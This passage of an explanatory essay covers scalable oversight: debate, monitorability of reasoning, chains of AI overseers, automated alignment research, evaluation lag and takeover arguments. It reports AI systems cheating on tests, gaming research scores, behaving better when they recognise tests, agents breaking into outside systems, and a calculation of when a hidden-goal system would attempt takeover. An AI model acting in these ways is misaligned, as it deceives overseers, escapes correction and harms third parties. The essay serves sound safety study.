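The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human length and speed, they made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An overseer can impose a similar limit. Kenton and colleagues found that without a limit, their critic soon won nearly every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but a subtle error can take more than that to explain.

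Most of the persuasion also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people contacted again five to ten months later. That helps little when a judge has to approve a system the same day. It matters more that nobody argued against the AI in these conversations, which made them closer to consultancy than to debate. The participants were also giving opinions on policy. A reviewer who can run a program can test it directly, but someone reviewing a thirty-year pension plan has to rely mostly on the argument, as Hackenburg's participants did.

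### Written reasoning that reveals less

Overseers can also read a model's written reasoning, which sometimes shows that a plausible answer came from a guess or a shortcut. In 2025, researchers including several from OpenAI called this a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure this, OpenAI has a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what Astra did on a task, such as whether a hint influenced its answer, and compares the replies with the known facts. The monitor sees only the written reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor generally did worse with Astra than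 with Sol when it saw only the reasoning or everything, but it did better when it saw only the actions and final answer. The decline was mostly because Astra writes less before answering and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but remained on some tasks.

OpenAI points out that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests, and that the signs of Astra evading monitors come mostly from tests that instructed it to try. It also says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. These replies are reasonable for Astra itself, but the evidence of better behaviour comes from tests, and overseers had valued the written reasoning partly as a check on such evidence.

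Outside critics worry more about future systems. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year developers will very probably no longer be able to rely on written reasoning as they do now. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes fears that other companies will copy and extend a design used in Astra until nobody can read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

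The calculations of the widening gap assumed that the help available to overseers would at worst stay the same. With Astra, the system became more capable while its written reasoning became less useful for oversight, so an overseer who relied mainly on reading that reasoning would have fallen behind for both reasons. However, how much Astra writes before it answers depends partly on design and training, and developers could give up some efficiency to keep its reasoning readable.

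## Using each generation of AI to oversee the next

One plan is to use each new model as an overseer once people have good reason to trust it, so that their AI help keeps up with the systems they review. A trusted model helps people check a slightly stronger one, and if the stronger one passes, it helps check the next. The people who start the chain never have to judge the last model directly, but they depend on every check in between being right.

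### From iterated amplification to automated researchers

The idea goes back to iterated amplification, a form of task-splitting that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into parts, gives the parts to copies of a model, and combines their answers. To find out whether a pension fund will run out of money by 2055, for example, the person might ask one copy how many people will have retired by then and another how much workers will have paid in. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer on its own. This makes the model a better assistant, so the person and the copies can give better answers together, and the process repeats.

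X begins by answering at random, so at first the team is no better than H alone. Once X can answer simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones. Throughout training, the team is only "modestly smarter" than a single copy of X. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model trained this way learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. The method can therefore work without correct answers to train on. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up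 real problems well enough.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person working with the model also inspects it whenever training changes it. The steps between one overseer and the next can then be very small.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, wanted AI to take over alignment research as well. In 2023 the team set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike argued that if people could align a model good enough at alignment research to help with the next one, and could check its work, they wouldn't need to work out for themselves how to align a superintelligence.

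Leike later moved to Anthropic and worked with Wen, Qiu and colleagues on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study of automated researchers. They argue that alignment has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. Thousands of automated researchers could in principle do months of human work in hours.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the plan as a sequence of agents. Agent N and human researchers study how to align Agent N+1, then estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk is low enough, the developer releases Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People have to establish that Agent 0 is trustworthy without help from any agent in the sequence.

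### Why the plan needs small steps

The hope is that aligning each new agent takes only slightly more skill than the previous agent already has. Situational Awareness compares overseeing a somewhat superhuman system to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a PhD, and overseeing a true superintelligence to a first-grader doing the same. If capability jumps sharply between generations, the trusted overseer may go from the high-school student's position to the first-grader's in a single handover.

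A leap may also produce a different kind of system. Aschenbrenner worries that a decade or more of progress could happen in less than a year, and that the resulting models may have new architectures and no longer reason in readable text. Overseers could then no longer check models by reading their reasoning, even though the stakes would be higher.

Small steps don't remove every danger, though. If a model has hidden aims but is too weak to get away with acting on them, it has good reason to behave well, pass its checks and become an overseer. It could then approve a successor with similar aims.

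### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the plan. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, a usually stronger model trying to get past it. Each model plays both roles and receives a separate Elo rating for each. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

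P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give even odds. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then ask how skill at one game depends on general ability, g. They model the relationship as a line with a plateau at each end:

- below a threshold g₁, the model can't really play, and small gains in general ability make no difference;
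- between g₁ and g₂, skill rises in a straight line;
- above g₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, and further ability adds nothing.

One test of this used a simple counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose among stronger ones, then levelled off once models found the winning strategy. This upper plateau limits the plan, because promoting a smarter overseer achieves nothing if the old one already oversees as well as the task permits.

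The main experiments used four games. The researchers measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer, with the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability | Success at 400 points |
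|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, the searchers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Monitors improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

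The debate result is weaker than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Wargames has the lowest figure even though greater ability favours the monitors, which implies that the escaping AI starts with a large advantage.

These percentages are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart. In the Backdoor Code games that the researchers ran, even the strongest attackers did little better than 50% against the weakest reviewers. The 10% estimate comes from extending the fitted lines. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid working backdoors better. Once nearly all their backdoors work, attackers can't improve further in this way, so the estimate for this game may be too pessimistic.

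### How many steps to take

Nested oversight, the paper's name for the chain, succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step. Suppose that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and A the overseer's advantage in the game over an opponent of the same general ability. The paper's formula then becomes

chance of success = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

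With a total gap of 1,000 points and an advantage of 400, it gives:

| Handovers | Size of each step | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 500 | 36% | 13% |
| 5 | 200 | 76% | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 85% | 19% |
| 20 | 50 | 88% | 8% |

Dividing the capability gap into steps helps a great deal at first. Beyond about five steps, adding more lowers the overall chance of success, because each handover becomes only slightly safer while the number of handovers grows. However small the steps, each has at most a 91% chance of succeeding, which is the overseer's chance against an equally capable system.

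One large step makes the whole chain less likely to succeed. If four of the five steps are 100 points and the other is 600, the total gap and the number of handovers stay the same, but the chance of success falls from 25% to 12%.

Small steps help only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight at equal ability. When this advantage, A, is zero, the overseer is always more likely to lose than win, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best. As A grows very large, the best step size approaches 174 points, regardless of the total gap. Developers can therefore improve their chances by choosing forms of oversight that favour the overseer, as well as by releasing models in smaller increments.

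The calculation has serious limits. Engels and colleagues multiplied the results of single games and never had one overseer train the next. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were prompted to. The experiments ran in early 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. Ordinary people's votes are also a rough measure of general ability. The relationship between step size and success is more believable than any of the percentages.

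### How errors add up along the chain

If each handover is independently sound with probability p, all n are sound with probability p^n. Ten handovers are all sound about 60% of the time if p is 95%, and about 90% of the time if p is 99%. Engels and colleagues suggest expressing the risk as a half-life. At 95% per handover, the chance that the whole chain is sound drops below half at the fourteenth handover. A developer who promoted a new overseer every two months would reach that point in a little over two years.

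But handovers are unlikely to be independent, and the dependence could make the chain either safer or more dangerous than p^n implies.

A chain of handovers is safer if they all succeed for the same reason. If every handover uses the same method, and that method has a 95% chance of working for models of all the relevant strengths, the whole chain has a 95% chance of being sound, however long it is. Later overseers may also repair earlier mistakes. If half of all unsound handovers are caught in time and fixed, a chain of ten independent handovers, each with a 95% chance of being sound, succeeds 78% of the time instead of 60%.

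Using each generation of AI to oversee the next is more dangerous if each handover is harder than the last. Suppose the first handover has a 1% chance of failing and the risk grows by half each time. The chance that the first five all succeed is then 87%, but for the first ten it is only 27%. A developer that has seen five successes could easily take them as proof that the method is reliable. An overseer may also pass on a blind spot too small to count as a failure, and training can enlarge it in the successor.

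Dependence also makes it harder to know p. Bowkis and colleagues imagine Agent N producing ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% beforehand and each paper independently halves the odds. Together, the ten papers reduce the chance to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 2%, more than eighty times higher, even if the agent reported every result honestly. Copies of one agent share weights and training data, so hidden connections of this sort may be more common in their work than in research by separate human teams.

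### What automated researchers have achieved

AI agents now do some of this research. In the study Leike co-wrote, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better methods of weak-to-strong training. Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

That is a remarkable result on the original task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on new kinds of problem, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made programming worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was too small to distinguish from chance, though they suspect that they applied the method badly.

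A deeper problem is that the agents' feedback depended on correct labels, which overseers of a superhuman system wouldn't have. The agents never saw the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap each attempt had recovered. Some agents also found ways around the task. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries. It also says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that the agents are not general-purpose alignment scientists.

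In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. Later, in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten kinds of ordinary misbehaviour, including deception, made-up claims and leaks of private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial took about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

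On all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a safety test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

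The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues point out. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs for up to two days. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so some of it is luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The paper's later version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

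One experiment in the study comes close to the plan because it used a slightly weaker model to help train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's index, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

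This is the most encouraging evidence so far that one generation can help align the next, but the step was tiny. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, two points is about seven weeks of progress, and it is smaller than the usual uncertainty in the scores. The early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also working to raise the score on that same audit, so 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

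### Whether safety research can keep pace

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before. Fast results on chosen safety tasks don't show that safety research as a whole has sped up as much, and Chen and colleagues say the effect of automation on alignment is hard to measure.

Bowkis and colleagues expect safety research to benefit less from automation because its results are harder to check. They borrow Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy ones, where they may not. Researchers who want a model to write better programs can run the programs. But they can't safely give a model a real chance to betray its users to find out whether it would, so they have to infer the answer from tests, weaker models and the model's internal workings, and use their judgement about how much that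 evidence proves.

Even if safety and capability researchers use the same AI agents, whichever field has more work that AI can't speed up will fall behind. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose judging what the results mean takes 30% of the time in a safety project and 10% in a capability project, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The safety project then goes 2.7 times as fast as before, and the capability project 5.3 times as fast.

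AI could speed up the judging too, but more errors might go undetected. Training for human approval tends to hide some of an agent's mistakes, and a human reviewer might not think to look for others. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but here people may discover them only after a developer has released a dangerous model.

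There are reasons to be more hopeful. Capability research also involves fuzzy judgements, such as whether a model has good taste in research problems. It is probably more limited by chips than safety research is. Chen and colleagues could test a safety method in half an hour on a single chip, while developers may need enormous training runs to test a new design. Anthropic also hopes that better ways of learning from weak supervision would let developers train agents to judge fuzzy work.

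Chen and colleagues nevertheless expect the quick experiments to become less useful. Some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, so each attempt at a fix would take much longer to test. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, though this hasn't been measured yet. The agents also need a benchmark to work towards, and nobody has written one for a failure that hasn't appeared. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of generation N+1 from what developers know at generation N. Developers could test such a forecaster on past models, whose failures they already know.

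## How late measurement hides the size of the gap

Overseers can only respond to abilities and failures that somebody has measured. The evaluation lag is the delay between a system gaining an ability and its overseers measuring it. If the lag is long, a gap that grew smoothly for a year can seem to have opened in a day, because overseers learn of the whole year's growth at once.

### A year without a reading

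The best-known measure of how much AI agents can do alone is the time horizon, which METR tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours:

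chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly its chances fall on longer tasks. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work by how long it would take a person. The agent usually finishes several times faster.

Suppose METR's tasks can measure horizons of up to 16 hours, and the best model has just reached 16. Horizons double every four months, and a new set of tasks takes a year to build. After m months, the true horizon is 16 × 2^(m/4) hours.

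| Months since the ceiling | True horizon | Reading on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | at least 16 |
| 8 | 64 hours | at least 16 |
| 12 | 128 hours | 128 hours, on the new tasks |

The chart shows a flat year and then an eightfold jump, but the growth was smooth throughout. During the year that looks flat, the tasks the best model could do grew from two days' work to more than three weeks' work.

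The size of the apparent jump depends on how fast time horizons grow. METR estimated in January 2026 that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, the true horizon would be about 275 hours after a year. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would be about 52 hours.

The new tasks also have to go well beyond 128 hours, or they will be too easy when METR releases them. To stay useful for another year, they must measure horizons of up to 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work. Someone has to do such tasks to find out how long they take, so each new set is likely to take longer to build than the last. METR can ask experts to estimate the time instead, as it already does for some tasks, but an estimate is weaker evidence than a measured time.

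Late evaluation makes the correction cycle longer. If overseers take a year to detect a problem and three months to diagnose it, fix it and check the fix, the cycle takes 15 months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the best model gains 17.5 points in that time, compared with 3.5 if overseers had detected the problem at once. Late measurement can therefore make a gap open abruptly when it would otherwise have opened gradually, even if AI improves no faster.

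### How METR's tasks ran out

In 2026 METR reached the limit of what its tasks could measure, soon after raising that limit. In January it had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

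Five tasks are too few to tell strong models apart. Suppose each takes 20 hours and b is 1. A model with a 16-hour horizon has a 44% chance of solving each task, and a model with a 32-hour horizon has a 62% chance. On average the first solves about two of the five and the second about three, so four months of progress raises the average score by only about one task. Repeated attempts help less than one might hope, because agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed on another third.

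Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people made too much of this, because Mythos exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate and plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right that a stricter standard would keep the suite useful for longer. With b at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so in the example it would reach 16 hours eight months after the 50% horizon does. But for some dangers, such as breaking into a network, an overseer needs to know what a model can do occasionally, because one success may be enough. METR also says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

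The scale is uneven below the ceiling too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A modest, steady improvement in skill could have looked like a sudden leap on METR's chart. The scale is much more even above 30 minutes, but results on these tasks can't show whether that continues far beyond 16 hours.

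METR anticipated the problem and was already building longer tasks when it published its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Its next major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came out on 20 November 2026, so the year-long wait in the worked example is realistic. About six and a half months passed between the notice on the old chart and the update, long enough for horizons to triple if they doubled every four months.

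Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as much longer and sometimes open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Newer models still did better than those of a year earlier, going from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Longer programming tasks can make it possible to measure stronger programming ability, but an overseer can't learn much from them about an AI system's ability to plan a pension system.

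### Broken tests and disputed scores

A faulty benchmark can delay measurement even when its problems are hard enough. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a time the standard test of AI coding ability. In February 2026, after the benchmark had been in use for about a year and a half, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions, so some of the models' apparent failures were faults in the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Since the faulty tests lower scores, nobody can correct an old score by simply adding or subtracting a few points.

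Cheating creates a different problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
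| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of a year and a half of progress at the four-month doubling pace. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the three values robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, mainly because of other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

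Testers may also fail to bring out an ability that a model has. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, the software that runs the agent. METR tries out the harness on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, and the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. Testing before a release can be more hurried. For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks.

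### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests, but the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made models more aware of being tested and more common when they made them less aware, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

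Misconduct can appear to fall when a model is only getting better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises, and in 10% of both real situations and the tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises half of its tests, overseers measure a rate of 5.5%. If a later version recognises 90%, they measure 1.9%. The measured rate has fallen by about two-thirds, but the model still misbehaves in 10% of real situations.

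The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, but was somewhat reassured by the model's fairly open misconduct, because OpenAI had found and reported it and would probably have noticed anything worse. METR adds that it could be more worrying if a future model showed much less misconduct, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A short test before release can't determine whether such a model behaves better or hides its misconduct better, since that requires access to the company's internal systems.

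### Use inside companies before outside testing

Outsiders usually measure a model after its developer has begun using it. METR publishes a model's time horizon in its tracker only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. It skips some models. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 still had no estimate after the May update. A company's own staff may already be using a more capable model, including for AI research.

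A company's own assessment can fill this gap only if its evidence is good. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. Anthropic also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

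METR still agreed with the conclusion. By then it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. This was reasonable evidence about this model, but some of it existed only because the model had been in use for months. Overseers can't rely on that kind of evidence before they release a dangerous model.

### Incidents found after the fact

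Two incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long detection can take. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. In the second case, on 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. Its developer learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later, and reported it to the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access.

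AI doesn't improve much in nine days, and even twelve weeks adds only about three points to the index at the recent pace. The larger danger is that the fault remains in the meantime, so other agents may repeat the behaviour and the developer may train new models in the same way. These delays are probably shorter than average, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually found.

### Ways to shorten the delay

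Overseers can extrapolate the trend instead of waiting for a new set of tasks. In the worked example, a simple extrapolation would have let them predict, a year in advance, the figure of 128 hours. METR used this kind of reasoning for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was "on-trend" and broadly matched an earlier METR forecast.

But trends can change just when overseers most need to rely on them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revisits forecasts made on 14 January about AI's programming ability in 2026. A month later, they already seemed much too conservative. Forecasts also can't show how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

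Extrapolation can also make AI look more capable than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares projected time horizons with results from work inside AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from index scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference comes from how people estimate task lengths, because METR's contractors don't know a project as well as the staff who work on it. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased.

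Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models real work of its own. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The gap between AI systems and their overseers may therefore be smaller on everyday work than the benchmarks suggest. But messy work is also harder to judge, and a model that does it badly may still fool a reviewer.

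Companies can measure such work continuously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* tracks how often agents complete real research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The tasks come from current work, so researchers can keep adding harder ones, which makes the measure less likely to hit a ceiling. However, OpenAI is grading its own models. It wants all AI labs to be required to publish indicators like these.

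Graded tests also help, because they record how well an agent does, not only whether it passes. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. In the first trial, which used a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the six models tested had horizons from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This test can measure higher levels of ability than a fixed list of tasks can, but it covers only one kind of research.

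Another proposal, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is to compare how well models predict text they haven't seen. Developers can measure this right after the first stage of training, before a model has learned to act as an assistant. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they came out nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, so overseers who relied on this measure would have missed it.

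Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, can see models and internal data before release. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the assessment METR published in November, and that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. Working inside the company allows a much closer look than ten days with a model. It also lets evaluators watch for changes between releases and investigate an incident while the records are fresh.

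However, METR depends on Anthropic for this access, and Anthropic could redact what METR published. Mother Jones contrasts this with the stricter independence expected of bank examiners. METR raised a similar concern about its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Embedded evaluators may learn about a dangerous ability months earlier, but regulators and other researchers will not necessarily find out any sooner.

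## Why smooth growth can still end in sudden loss of correction

Finding a dangerous ability early helps only if overseers can still change the system or turn it off. Some researchers expect AI systems to become able to prevent both. They think overseers could then lose control suddenly, even after years of small, well-measured improvements.

### The before-and-after argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000. They divide AI development into two periods. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried. Their case comes down to five premises:

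1. If AI keeps improving, one system, or several together, will eventually be able to take control from people and resist correction.
2. Before that point, people survive AI failures and can learn from them. After it, one serious failure is permanent.
3. Developers therefore have to rely on safety methods that they could only test Before.
4. Conditions After differ in a way that matters, because only then does a system have a real chance of taking over.
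5. The methods developers are likely to have by then won't carry over to the new conditions.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the first AI able to take over will almost certainly be unsafe, and that nobody will get a second try.

None of these premises is about how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky replies to people who expect gradual progress that even if the move from Before to After is smooth, lessons from one still need to hold in the other. You can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching what they do with ten dollars, because they know which sum is worth stealing. The book's online supplement has a similar example, in which you test a colleague called Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob may behave well in the town only because the townspeople can still throw him out.

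*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a 2025 defence of the book by a MIRI researcher, compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers spotted late. Past spaceflights would provide useful experience, but people would have only one chance because failure would be permanent. The researcher agrees that slow progress would help and considers present safety research relevant but insufficient.

### The treacherous turn

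In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system with harmful aims has good reason to behave well while people can still stop it, and to misbehave once they can't. He called this change the treacherous turn. In one of his examples, driverless vehicles and other AI systems have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and over many years people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. That conclusion stops being reliable once a system is smart enough to see that it should behave well until people can't stop it.

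A simple calculation shows how smooth growth could produce this sudden change. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 1, and a failed attempt costs it c, compared with continuing to behave. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worthwhile when

p > c / (1 + c)

If c is 9, the system waits until its first attempt has a 90% chance of success. That chance could rise from zero by one percentage point a month for seven and a half years without overseers seeing anything wrong. If it rose half as fast, the wait would last fifteen years, but the first attempt would be just as likely to succeed.

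The argument assumes that this system has lasting aims, plans ahead, judges its chances accurately and hides what it wants. In *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum discussion of the book ("FOOM" is a nickname for an explosive takeoff), one participant objects that such a series of assumptions can't support near-certainty unless each is well above 90% likely. Four independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have only a 66% chance of all being true, which would still be an alarming risk but is far from near-certainty.

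### The sharp left turn

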